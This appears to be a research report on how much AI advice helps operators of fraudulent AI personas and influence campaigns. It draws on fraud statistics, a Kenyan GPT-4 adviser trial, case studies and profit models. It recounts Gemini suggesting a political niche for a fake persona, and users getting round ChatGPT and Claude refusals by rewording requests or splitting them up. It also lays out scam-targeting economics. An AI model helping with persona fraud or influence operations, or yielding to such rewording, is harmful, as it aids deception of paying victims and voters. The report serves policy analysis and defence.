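| Type of fraud | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Average loss if AI mentioned | Average loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 6.0% | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 2.7% | $30,000 | $40,000 |

Investment victims who mentioned AI lost about a quarter more than those who didn't, while romance victims who mentioned it lost about a quarter less. Romance victims who spot a fake picture may stop paying sooner, and deepfake investment advertisements may attract richer victims, so these differences don't show whether AI helps or hinders either kind of fraudster. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints, so the percentages in the table may be too low.

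The FBI's figures are more useful for checking Gemini's claim to Sam that older Americans have more money to spend. People aged 60 and over reported $584 million of the romance losses, or about $57,000 per complaint, compared with about $27,000 for everybody else, including people who gave no age. The figures support the advice about age, but they don't cover its claims about conservatives or men, and losing savings to a supposed fiancé is very different from buying a subscription.

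The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, keeps a separate count. FTC (2026) reports that losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025. It gives the total as "$1.48 million", evidently a misprint for billion, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* cites an FTC figure of $1.16 billion for the first nine months alone. An FTC official said in PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* that investment scams made up about half of all reported fraud losses in 2025, which is roughly $8 billion of a total of about $16 billion. The FTC's and FBI's totals can't be added together, because the FTC also collects reports from other government agencies and some losses probably appear in both.

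In the third quarter of 2025, the median romance scam loss was $2,218, but the average was about $35,500 because a few victims lost very large sums. Sam's customers would hardly show up in these statistics, because someone who paid $20 a month for a year would have lost $240 and might be too embarrassed to report it or might not feel cheated.

Figures from outside the United States are harder to interpret. The OECD's July entry mentions £1.28 billion of fraud in Britain alongside the FBI's AI-related losses, but gives no source for the British figure. That sum is around $1.7 billion, nearly twice the American figure, although Britain has only about a fifth of the population, so it probably includes many kinds of fraud, with or without AI.

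The Consumer Federation of America has tried to correct for victims who don't report fraud. It estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's figures, so it seems to have applied one multiplier to everything. This allows for unreported fraud, but not for victims who report a fraud without realising that AI was involved.

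### Why neither source measures uplift

The number of AI frauds in any of these records depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share where someone notices AI × share that someone reports

If recorded cases double, AI may have made fraud more effective, but it may also be that more people tried it, victims got better at spotting fake pictures, or database editors searched another country's newspapers. The records do not measure the number of attempts, because a persona that attracts no customers leaves no victim to complain and nothing for a journalist to report.

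The data also lack a comparison without AI. The FBI did not track AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend yet. Records of total losses go back further, but they give little sign that AI has helped romance scammers in particular. Romance scam losses reported to the FTC rose by 22% in 2025, while losses to all fraud rose by about 25%. Among people aged 60 and over, romance scam losses reported to the FBI rose by 50% and total losses by 59%. This is weak evidence, because AI may be helping every kind of fraudster and reporting habits may have changed.

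### Better records

Incident databases could easily be improved by recording the role of AI in more detail. Editors could mark separately whether a model made the pictures or voice, wrote the messages, held the conversation, or helped choose the audience, persona or price. A second field could record the evidence for AI's role, such as a chat log, the operator's own account or the victim's impression. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) would suit both fields. The OECD also plans to add court rulings to its monitor, which could help more than extra news coverage because prosecutors can obtain a defendant's chats. The FBI could ask people who mention AI what made them suspect it.

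These changes would show how often operators receive advice, but not how much it helps them. To measure that, researchers would need to link a subscription site's earnings records with an AI company's records of what the same operators asked, including operators who earned nothing. Linking the records would raise serious privacy problems, and operators who ask for advice may be more ambitious than those who don't. If a company stopped its model on a known date from recommending audiences for invented people, researchers could avoid some of these problems by comparing the earnings of personas launched just before and just after the change.

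## What operators would achieve without the advice

Sam had failed at five small ventures when he asked Gemini for help. Without its advice he might have failed again, or he might have copied the soldier he had seen on Instagram and done nearly as well. Nobody can know which, but researchers have given AI advisers to some small business owners and not to others, which shows how much such advice helps on average.

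### A GPT-4 adviser for Kenyan businesses

For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as poultry farms, fast-food joints and internet cafes. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. Nine in ten made between about $15 and $340 a month.

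The researchers randomly gave half of the owners free use of a WhatsApp assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its instructions described Kenyan small businesses, so that someone who needed capital would hear about informal savings groups rather than venture capital funds. It usually answered a question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got a business guide written for developing countries. The guide served as a placebo, since owners may report better results simply because somebody offered help. The researchers asked all the owners about revenue and profits four times over the next two months, and 97% answered every time.

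On average, the assistant made no detectable difference in the trial. The estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16) or a loss of 0.01 (−0.14 to 0.07), depending on how tightly the researchers capped extreme values. The researchers equate 0.16 standard deviations with a monetary gain of about 13%, so a large average benefit is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

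The average combines two groups that seem to have fared differently. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the assistant lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half before the trial, and may have raised it by over 15% for those in the stronger half. In the 2024 version, the confidence interval for the weaker group lay entirely below zero, while the interval for the stronger group just included zero, so the evidence for harm is stronger.

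The researchers planned this comparison in advance but arrived at their explanation by exploring the data afterwards. The stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A program trained to predict an owner's group from the questions did no better than chance. Each owner received about 24 suggestions on average, and the weaker owners tended to pick generic ones. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Cutting prices or buying advertisements loses money unless it brings in enough extra customers.

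Stronger owners more often found changes specific to their business. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet cafe, and another found a way to keep working through power cuts. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article by the researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a car-wash owner who began selling cold drinks to waiting customers. The researchers conclude that the owner's judgement decides whether an AI adviser helps. The data fit that conclusion, though stronger owners may also have had more cash to try things.

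### Trials with newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and 80% of the Kenyan owners had never used generative AI. Newer models might give better advice, and users may have become better at getting it. The trials that would test this most directly have no reported results.

*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes the closest successor to the Kenyan trial. The new trial gives 166 business owners in Kampala a language model set up to help them understand their customers and increase demand, and compares their sales and profits with those of 166 others. The owners got access in November 2025, and the trial runs until the end of 2027. If results vary as much among these owners as they did in Kenya, the confidence interval will be about 40% wider than the Kenyan one, and the trial will probably not detect a true gain of 0.1 standard deviations.

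Two other trials test an assistant's advice less directly. Cirera (2026), in *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, plans a final survey of 600 firms in 2027, but the trial combines digital tools with information about registering a business and how other firms perform. Balmaceda and Ronconi (2025), in *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs*, offer half of their participants a course in using generative AI, so their trial tests the training rather than an assistant's advice.

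*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a completed trial of a different kind, which found a large benefit from strategic information. Some of the 515 high-growth startups in the trial received case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These startups found 44% more uses for AI, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the control group. All the startups had access to leading models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*), so the difference came from knowing where to use the tools.

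The trial is good evidence that strategic information can help a lot when everyone has the same tools, as the advice view requires. But people chose the case studies, so the trial does not show that a model can supply such information. The gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms. A few very successful firms can nearly double the average while the typical firm gains little, and a student working alone is unlikely to resemble the best-performing startups.

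A laboratory experiment on pricing tested language models both as advisers and as players. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of participants write rules for setting prices, which then competed for 50 rounds. Giving participants a cooperative strategy to start from produced the highest prices, and advice from a language model did not raise prices further. When models played each other, those that reason step by step kept prices substantially higher than people did, while models without that ability set low prices. Newer models can evidently be good at strategy in a simple market with clear rules, but people who only consult a model may still get little of that benefit, because they have to decide what to ask and whether to follow the answer.

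AI that does part of the work has a better record in business than AI that gives advice. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments with seven uses of AI at an online retailer, including customer service chatbots and titles for advertisements. The sales gains ranged from zero to 16.3%. But the retailer already had customers, and its staff could choose where to use AI, so a new persona might not gain as much.

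### People who would not otherwise have started

The Kenyan trial included only people who already had a business, so it could not measure whether an adviser leads more people to start one. If someone would have done nothing without the adviser, all of their profit counts as uplift.

*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) examined records of more than 12.8 million new firms in China. After ChatGPT's release, more firms opened in areas with more AI expertise, and small and first-time founders accounted for the entire increase. The study does not show whether these firms made money. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), a study of product launches, found that more people were launching products alone, but teams took a growing share of the highest rankings. Neither study separates advice from other kinds of help, such as writing code.

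If persona operators behave similarly, AI will lead to many more invented women, most of whom will fail to make much money. The total harm could still increase, because a thousand operators who each take $50 from their followers take as much in total as ten who each take $5,000. AI probably did little to make Sam more likely to try, since he kept starting new ventures whether or not they worked, and he had decided to make a persona before he asked Gemini which audience to choose.

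### From a car wash to an invented nurse

The Kenyan owners resemble Sam in some ways. Most were young and educated, and the $100 a month he expected from a part-time job is well within the range of their profits. About a fifth of their questions were mainly about new business ideas, which is close to what he asked Gemini. His five failures suggest that he was one of the weaker performers, whom the assistant harmed.

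The result for the average operator depends on how many of them can judge advice well. If the weaker ones lose 10% and the stronger ones gain 15%, then

average change = (share of stronger operators × 15%) − (share of weaker operators × 10%)

If strong and weak operators are equally common, the average gain is 2.5%. The average is zero if 40% are strong, and a 5% loss if only 20% are. In that last case, the assistant could make the typical persona operator slightly poorer while still helping the few who get news coverage.

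These percentages probably don't apply directly to personas, because bad advice does less harm to a persona operator. A shopkeeper who cuts prices loses money on every sale to a customer who would have paid the full price. An operator with 50 followers has almost no income to lose, and can replace a failed character the same afternoon. Operators also see within days how many people viewed a post or subscribed, so they can test an assistant's suggestion even if they can't judge it in advance.

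A persona's earnings can also grow far more than a car wash's. A car wash can clean only so many cars a day, while one popular video can bring a persona thousands of followers. Good advice might therefore help only a few operators, but help them a great deal. A trial with 640 people and two months of results could easily miss such a benefit, especially if the researchers capped the highest incomes, as Otis and colleagues did for good statistical reasons.

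In other respects, advice should be less useful to a persona operator than to the Kenyan business owners. The owners could describe their businesses honestly, but a fraudster who hides the purpose of a request gets advice meant for a different business. The owners also knew their customers, which helped them spot suggestions that wouldn't work. Sam knew American politics unusually well, but a foreign operator who didn't would find it harder to tell a good niche from a stereotype. The benefits of good advice also may not last as long for an operator, because a platform may delete a persona just as it becomes profitable, whereas a shop can keep its customers for years.

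The trial is a much poorer guide to influence operations, because their operators rarely find out whether advice has worked. Follower counts can even mislead them, because the posts that existing supporters like most may not persuade anyone else.

### Guides, search engines and other models

Marketers have long told beginners to choose a niche, and the character brief that Rijo describes includes one. Anyone with a search engine could find that advice before chatbots gave it, and an operator who doesn't ask a chatbot can still look for it there.

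A beginner following general advice of this kind would know to pick a niche, a city and a backstory, but not to make the persona a conservative nurse from Buffalo. Sam could have learned which choices work by studying other people's accounts, including the soldier's, but he would have needed to notice that politics, and not just the pictures, was attracting the followers. A careful person could have worked that out in an afternoon, although Sam at first did not.

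People also sell courses on running AI influencers, and members of online forums exchange free tips. A good course could be more useful than a chatbot, because the teacher may have run such an account and seen what failed. But a teacher who earns more from students than from personas has a reason to exaggerate how easy the business is, and someone who finds a niche that works very well gains more by keeping it secret. A $100 course would also have cost Sam a month's part-time wages.

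Gemini's advantage was therefore mostly convenience. It gave Sam free advice that applied a standard marketing principle to his problem and suggested an audience that was already visible online.

However, people might not have used a substitute even if one was available. Only one of the 640 Kenyan owners mentioned the free guide when describing changes to their business, while 275 of the 322 with access to the assistant asked it at least one question. Many beginners would never have read the available advice on niches, so their realistic alternative to a chatbot is guessing. But the Kenyan owners used their assistant and still earned no more on average, so consulting an adviser is not enough to raise profits.

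The easiest substitute for one chatbot is another. Sam used Grok for the explicit pictures. OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier removal, and Anthropic then found the Kenyan user who ordered tweets in batches of 50. If two assistants give similar advice, an operator who loses access to one can switch to the other in a few minutes. The uplift from Gemini alone could then be almost zero even if the uplift from chatbots as a whole were large.

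### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In the best-documented case of a model refusing to plan an influence operation, the operation seems to have gone ahead anyway. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused the request, in which the user had supplied six themes, including immigration, the cost of living and American tariffs.

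About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered all six original themes except Inner Mongolia. OpenAI then found a hashtag from the report on several websites, along with cartoons attacking Takaichi that its own models did not appear to have made. This independent evidence makes it likely that the campaign happened, though much of the detail comes from the user.

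ChatGPT had refused to develop a plan, but the user already had the main ideas for it. The user also described 300 people working on such operations in one province, and teams that had experimented with Chinese models on their own computers. An organisation like that can write its own plan or ask a different model, so the refusal probably delayed it by a few hours.

The campaign achieved very little. None of the videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on one art site had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The refusal probably contributed little to this failure, because the same unit's other posts also attracted very little engagement, and a well-written plan would not have protected the accounts from removal.

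A refusal might matter more to a novice with no colleagues and no plan. Someone only mildly interested may take it as a warning and give up, or may not know what else to ask. But a novice can also open another chatbot, or leave out the incriminating part and ask again. The company behind the Malaysian platform similarly softened its wording when Claude refused, and kept building. No study has measured how many lone operators give up after a refusal, and those who do are unlikely to appear in takedown reports. The Takaichi case is therefore good evidence that refusals don't stop a state body, but little evidence of how they affect students.

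### Why niche advice is hard to refuse

Unlike the request to discredit Takaichi, which described a covert political attack, a request for a profitable niche for an AI influencer describes a legal business. An honest operator who plans to label the character as artificial could type the same words as a fraudster who plans to hide it. Google said of the Emily Hart case that Gemini had answered a question about reaching people with particular political beliefs, which is a reasonable description of that one request.

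Refusing these requests could block more honest users than deceivers. Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant for such a niche and 500 of them intend to deceive their followers. A filter that blocks 80% of the deceivers and 5% of the honest users would stop 400 deceivers and 475 honest people. More than half of its refusals would be mistakes, and it would be even less accurate if both groups worded their requests identically.

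Scale makes some other requests easier to recognise. Anthropic reports that Claude declined to create large numbers of fake personas for a China-based surveillance operation. Sam needed only one persona. Later requests, such as one to convince a worried subscriber that the character is real, may expose a lone operator. By then the operator already has the niche, so a refusal comes too late to withhold the strategic advice, though it still limits the help with deception.

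The companies' rules are broad enough to cover persona fraud. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* banned "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" as well as political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means using accounts together while hiding who controls them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes similar rules from other companies. Midjourney forbids images meant to deceive or defraud, as well as images for political campaigns. Amazon bans users from misrepresenting themselves or their services. Cohere bans fraud and requires developers to get approval for their planned uses of its models.

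These rules differ more over politics than over fraud. OpenAI's and Midjourney's clauses on campaigns could cover a political persona that takes no money. Anthropic's rule on coordinated accounts fits a network better than a single invented persona like Emily Hart. Bans on impersonation also fit her poorly if they only prohibit pretending to be a particular real person. A general ban on deceit covers her more clearly.

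Cohere could use its approval process to ask developers about an operator's intentions in advance, but a fraudster can lie on a form, and somebody using an ordinary chatbot doesn't fill one in. The other companies' rules depend on what the operator does later on a different company's website, so an assistant can't determine from a question about niches alone whether the operator will break the rules.

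An assistant could instead answer the question and include disclosure in the plan. Rijo notes that American endorsement rules already cover virtual influencers and that New York now fines advertisers who knowingly fail to disclose a synthetic performer. Advice to label the character would help honest beginners follow the law, with little downside for them. Determined fraudsters would ignore it, but it might influence someone like Sam, who says many of his subscribers didn't mind when he told them the truth.

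### Acting on accounts and payments

If advice is so hard to refuse, it may be better to act where the deception becomes visible. A social media platform can see whether a character has a label, and a subscription site can see whether her followers are paying. These companies can also act against an operator whether the strategy came from a chatbot, a course or a friend, and deleting an account also takes away its followers.

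Companies also see different parts of an operation and can alert each other. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, then passed further information to other companies and the authorities. The scammers moved between romance, investment, gambling and fake law enforcement schemes. Removing such a group's accounts disrupts all its schemes, whereas a platform that blocks only one kind of scheme would soon miss the group.

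Payment companies have a further advantage in fraud cases because every fraudster eventually needs to receive money. A subscription site could require creators of artificial characters to prove their own identity, and could show customers a clear label before they pay. It could also hold a new creator's earnings for a few weeks so that customers have time to complain, which would delay payment to honest creators but might prevent fraudsters from being paid.

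Critics can reply that this approach usually begins after people have been deceived. Instagram banned Emily Hart only after Sam had begun to make money, and a banned operator can return. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi man to try to open new accounts. The labels that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube ask for also depend on the operator's honesty, so platforms still have to identify the people who don't use them. If they rely on software, they will sometimes accuse real women of being artificial. An influence operator may never receive a payment that anyone could block, and private messages are harder to monitor than public posts.

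A refusal comes before any harm and has very little downside when the request is plainly deceptive, so AI companies still have good reason to refuse such requests and ban the people who make them. For niche advice given to lone fraudsters, the case for acting on accounts and payments is stronger, because the request looks innocent while the unlabelled account taking money looks suspicious. The balance is less clear for influence operations, because platforms can remove the accounts but have to find them without a payment trail or customer complaints.

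### A trial that deceives nobody

Researchers could measure the value of advice legally by recruiting beginners to promote a real product, such as a language course, through a virtual influencer labeled as AI-generated in every post. All participants would use the same AI tools for pictures and captions and have access to a search engine and a free marketing guide. Only half would also get an assistant's advice about which audience to choose.

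Each participant should choose an audience before the researchers reveal who gets the assistant. Those who get it could then revise their choices. The original choices would show how often people find the advised audience by themselves, which nobody can work out from Sam's story. They would also show whether the assistant sometimes leads people to drop a better idea. Participants would have to plan under supervision, because at home they could consult their own chatbots.

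Running a separate campaign for every beginner would be expensive, and luck would affect the results. As a rule of thumb, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect needs

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 400 people in each group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 would require about 1,600. The Kenyan researchers could reduce the noise with records of earlier profits, but beginners have none.

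A cheaper design would test the audiences instead of the participants. If 800 beginners chose only 40 different audiences, the researchers could run one large campaign for each audience, with the same character, product and budget. They would credit each participant with the profit from the audience they chose, so one lucky video could no longer make a bad choice look good. The advertising platform would still decide which members of each audience saw the posts, so the researchers would need to use identical settings and treat small differences with caution.

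The design should include participants whose choices earn nothing, and should report the median profit as well as the average. The researchers could also compare people who have run a business before with those who haven't, to see whether advice again helps stronger performers but harms weaker ones. Adding an experienced marketer's choices would show how close the assistant brings a beginner to expert judgement. *Pocket Expert or Placebo?* makes a similar comparison between ordinary shoppers, shoppers with AI help and experts, who all choose products from a fictional online shop.

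To protect customers, the researchers should sell a useful product at a fair price, offer refunds, and prevent the character from sending private messages. They should exclude audiences defined by loneliness, illness or debt. An ethics board should approve the plan, and the published results should give the size of the uplift without naming the most profitable audiences, because fraudsters could use that information. A fictional shop with volunteer customers would be even safer, but what people buy with play money is a poor guide to what they would buy with their own.

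Customers who know that a character is artificial may choose differently from people who think she is real. The trial would therefore measure how much an assistant improves a beginner's choice of audience, not how much a fraudster would earn from it. For influence operations, researchers could use the same method with a labelled public message, such as one about organ donation. Participants would choose which group should receive it, and consenting members of each group would give their opinions before reading it and again a month later.

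## Strategic advice and content generation compared in one calculation

Good strategic advice mostly raises an operator's revenue, while content generation mostly lowers the operator's costs. The profit formula can put both in dollars. As an illustration, suppose a persona reaches 100,000 people a month, 0.05% of them pay, and each pays $10. The operator spends 60 hours a month on the persona and could earn $5 an hour doing something else:

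profit = (100,000 × 0.05% × $10) − (60 × $5) = $500 − $300 = $200

If an assistant and an image model cut the work to 19 hours and cost $20 a month, costs would fall to $115 and profit would rise by $185 to $385. If the operator instead did all the work by hand but followed advice that doubled the conversion rate, profit would rise by $500. Advice that raised the conversion rate by only a tenth would add $50.

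Advice is therefore worth more than the labour saving only if it raises revenue by more than 37%:

break-even rise = (hours saved × value of an hour − cost of tools) ÷ revenue = (41 × $5 − $20) ÷ $500 = 37%

Existing measurements fall on both sides of this figure, though none involved a persona. Personalising messages added about 5% in the Levers study, and a gain of that size would be worth $25 here. A difference of almost 80%, like the one between audiences for the crossword app, would be worth almost $400. The AI adviser in Kenya made no detectable difference to the average business.

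If the operator had a 63% chance of choosing the better audience without advice, advice that doubles revenue is worth $185 a month on average, the same as the labour saving. If the operator would instead have found that audience by trial and error after three months, the advice is worth $1,500 in total, and the total labour saving overtakes it in the ninth month. But many personas don't last nine months, which favours advice. Emily Hart's Instagram account seems to have lasted a month or two.

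### Prices, wages and earnings

A payment of $10 is realistic, since Fanvue lets creators charge subscribers between $3.99 and $100 a month. The site keeps 20% of what creators earn, according to Sacra's *Fanvue*. The operator therefore receives $8 of every $10, which raises the break-even from 37% to 46%. Tips might make up the difference. Sam told KQED that people tipped Emily $10 or $20, and one man sent $50.

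The 19 hours fits Sam's claim that he worked 15 to 25 hours a month, and ChatGPT's paid version cost $20 a month in 2023. The 60 hours is a guess, and so is the conversion rate, because nobody seems to have published a measured one for synthetic personas.

Revenue of $500 a month is probably optimistic for a typical operator. Sacra's *OnlyFans* estimates that fans paid about $7.8 billion in 2025 across 5.0 million creator accounts, or $130 a month per account. Most accounts earn less than the average, since the top 0.01% of creators took 6.8% of all spending in 2024, according to Epyllion (2025). But the average includes abandoned accounts, so somebody who works 60 hours a month should earn more than the average.

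The table gives monthly profit when one assumption changes at a time.

| | Neither | Advice that doubles revenue | Content generation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $200 | $700 | $385 | $885 |
| An hour is worth $1 | $440 | $940 | $461 | $961 |
| An hour is worth $20 | −$700 | −$200 | $100 | $600 |
| Revenue is $130 before any advice | −$170 | −$40 | $15 | $145 |
| No persona without generated images | $0 | $0 | $385 | $885 |

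The comparison depends heavily on the value of the operator's time. At about $1 an hour, which Sam expected from a part-time job, content generation saves only $21 a month, and advice is worth more if it raises revenue by over 4%. For somebody who could earn $20 an hour, content generation cuts costs by $800 a month. But that person would lose $700 a month without AI and would presumably give up, so the gain is the $100 monthly profit that AI makes possible.

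All of this assumes that content generation leaves revenue unchanged, which may be wrong. Net Influencer's *AI Role in Creator Monetization Shifts From Content Output to Fan Engagement* repeats a claim by Fanvue that creators who use AI-assisted messaging earn 6.3 times as much as those who don't. This is poor evidence of an effect, because Fanvue offers such a tool, and creators with many paying fans have more messages to answer and so more reason to use one. The same article quotes Mike Dee, chief executive of Playstack, as saying that subscription revenue fell by 18% in one billing cycle when replies took longer than 48 hours. If faster replies reversed a loss of that size, revenue in the original example would rise from $500 to about $610. Content generation would then be worth $295, and advice would have to raise revenue by 59% to match it.

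### When the gains don't add up

The gain from using both kinds of help equals the sum of the separate gains in the first two rows of the table, but not in the others. When an hour is worth $20, or revenue starts at $130, advice alone still leaves the operator with a loss, so a sensible operator would not act on it. Once content generation has made the persona profitable, the same advice adds $500 or $130.

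The last row is the extreme case, in which the persona could not exist without generated images. Advice alone is worth nothing because there is nothing to sell, and content generation alone is worth $385. Together they are worth $885. The extra $500 requires both, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to either the advice or the images.

Sam's case probably falls between the first row and the last. Other people had built political personas from photographs of real women, so Emily's posts did not need generated images. But Sam also sold new pictures of her, and he would eventually have run out of stolen photographs. His Indian persona had failed partly because she looked fake, which suggests that good advice would not have made up for bad images.

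If advice doubles the number of subscribers, an operator who answers them by hand has twice as many messages to write, and the extra hours offset part of the $500. Sam avoided most of this work. He said that Emily received 100 to 300 Instagram messages a day, which he mostly ignored, and he could automate his replies to paying subscribers with Fanvue's own AI feature. Answering 200 messages a day, at one minute each, would have taken him 100 hours a month.

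### Why scammers look for gullible people

Content generation can also make some kinds of advice less valuable. The reasoning comes from *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), in which Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, considers why email scammers named a country that many people already associated with fraud. He argues that the emails cost almost nothing to send, but every person who answers takes up hours of the scammer's time. An absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious later, and leaves the few who might send money. A more believable email would attract more victims, but the scammer would waste so much time on everybody else that profit would fall.

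On this account, a reply is worth sending if

chance of payment × gain > cost of the conversation

where the gain is the payment before subtracting that cost. If a successful scam brings in $200 and a conversation costs $10 in labour, the chance of payment has to be above 5%. If a model can hold the conversation for $0.10, a chance of 0.05% is enough.

Herley's model also assumes that scammers can partly tell who is likely to pay. In one example, a success earns nine times what a failed attempt costs, and the scammer can tell a person who would pay from one who wouldn't 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the people who would pay. If only one in a hundred would pay, that share drops to 34%, because the scammer has to pursue only the most promising targets. The number of victims therefore falls about 24-fold when potential victims become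 ten times rarer. Under the same formulas, the share would return to 82% if conversations cost a tenth as much.

A simpler case shows how this affects the value of good selection. Suppose 1,000 people write to a persona and ten of them would eventually pay $200.

| Cost of each conversation | Profit from answering everyone | Profit from answering only the ten payers |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$8,000 | $1,900 |
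| $0.10 | $1,900 | $1,999 |

If each conversation costs $10, an operator who can't tell which people will pay should answer nobody, so knowing this is worth $1,900. If each conversation costs 10 cents, that knowledge is worth only $99.

When conversation is cheap, an operator has less need to filter the people who write, but still needs to attract the right ones. If a better niche raised the number of payers among the 1,000 from ten to 20, an operator with 10-cent conversations would earn $2,000 more. An operator with $10 conversations who answered everybody would still lose money. Gemini's advice to Sam was about which people to attract, so cheap replies probably made it more valuable. Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who target internet users for money need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of targets or an efficient way to find viable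 targets. A model that chats cheaply helps with the costs, so its operator can be less precise about whom to pursue.

Herley found that 51% of the scam emails in an online catalogue mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country, but he did not test which emails made money, and scammers may have copied one another. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues are better evidence that scammers filter targets because conversation takes a lot of work. Workers in romance scams had to find out a target's job, city and investment experience in the first few conversations, and they dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

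In *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied Herley's argument to language models. They predicted that a single scammer with a laptop would be able to run hundreds or thousands of scams at once, and that subtler stories would catch people who would never believe a Nigerian prince. Costs have slowed this in some kinds of crime. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), on hacking and blackmail, concluded that the attacks it described were probably still too expensive to be profitable but would soon become so. Scam compounds already have forced labour that is cheaper than a model, and Greenberg's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) reports that they sometimes also collect ransoms for their workers.

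Cheap conversation also weakens a defence Herley recommended, which was to waste scammers' time with fake victims. A thousand fake victims would cost a scammer $10,000 at $10 a conversation, but $100 at 10 cents.

### What cheap text is worth to a propagandist

An influence operator doesn't need to find people who will pay, and lower costs can change opinions only if the operator spends the savings on reaching more people. Micah Musser, then at Georgetown University, modeled those savings in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser used job advertisements and news reports about Russian propaganda offices to estimate that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour. By these estimates, a human-written post cost about 44 cents on average.

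Musser then supposed that a model writes drafts and a person checks them. If checking is four times as fast as writing, the person breaks even when one draft in four is usable, ignoring the small cost of running the model. Musser was unsure how much faster checking is, so he tried values from two to ten times, and the share of usable drafts needed to break even averaged 25% (95% interval 12% to 51%). A highly reliable model cut the cost of content by up to 70%. With 75% of drafts usable, a campaign of ten million posts saved about $3 million, or 30 cents a post, though the interval runs from 4 to 94 cents.

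The model prices are from 2023, but this matters little when a person checks every draft. Running the model cost about one cent per draft, so even a free model would save only about a cent more per post. A better model saves more than a cheaper one because people discard fewer of its drafts. Operators who skip the checking save the most. Generating 1,500 short posts, the same number as the Bangladeshi man's headlines, would have cost $3.60 at OpenAI's 2023 price for its most powerful model, compared with about $660 at Musser's average for human writers.

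Musser also looked at whether AI companies could make misuse too expensive by detecting it. If the only alternative is writing by hand, a company has to detect about 4% of outputs to deter a propagandist from using a model whose outputs are usable 75% of the time. But a propagandist can switch to a model that anyone can download. If that model is 90% as good, detection can add less than 2.5 cents to the cost of each post.

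A lone operator who publishes 300 posts a month would save only about $90, at 30 cents a post. That would buy about 800 followers at the 11 cents per follower that the French and Spanish network on Meta's platforms spent on advertising, or five or six at the Burke Institute's $16. Musser's figures also exclude any improvement in the quality of the writing and the cost of maintaining fake accounts, which he thinks may exceed the cost of the content.

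The same comparison works for opinion change, again with illustrative numbers. If an operator reaches 100,000 people and public posts move their opinions by an average of 0.1 percentage points, the total change is 10,000 points. Advice that doubled the number of people reached would add 10,000 points, while making the posts 5% more persuasive by personalising them would add 500. If 1% of the original 100,000 also had a private conversation in which a model moved each of them 5 points further than the operator could have, that would add 5,000.

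The ranking depends mainly on how many more people an operator can reach with good advice, how many people will talk to the persona, and how much an ordinary post changes a reader's mind. All three are largely unknown for lone operators. If posts moved readers by 0.02 points instead of 0.1, doubling the audience would add only 2,000 points, and using the model to hold the private conversations would add more than the advice.
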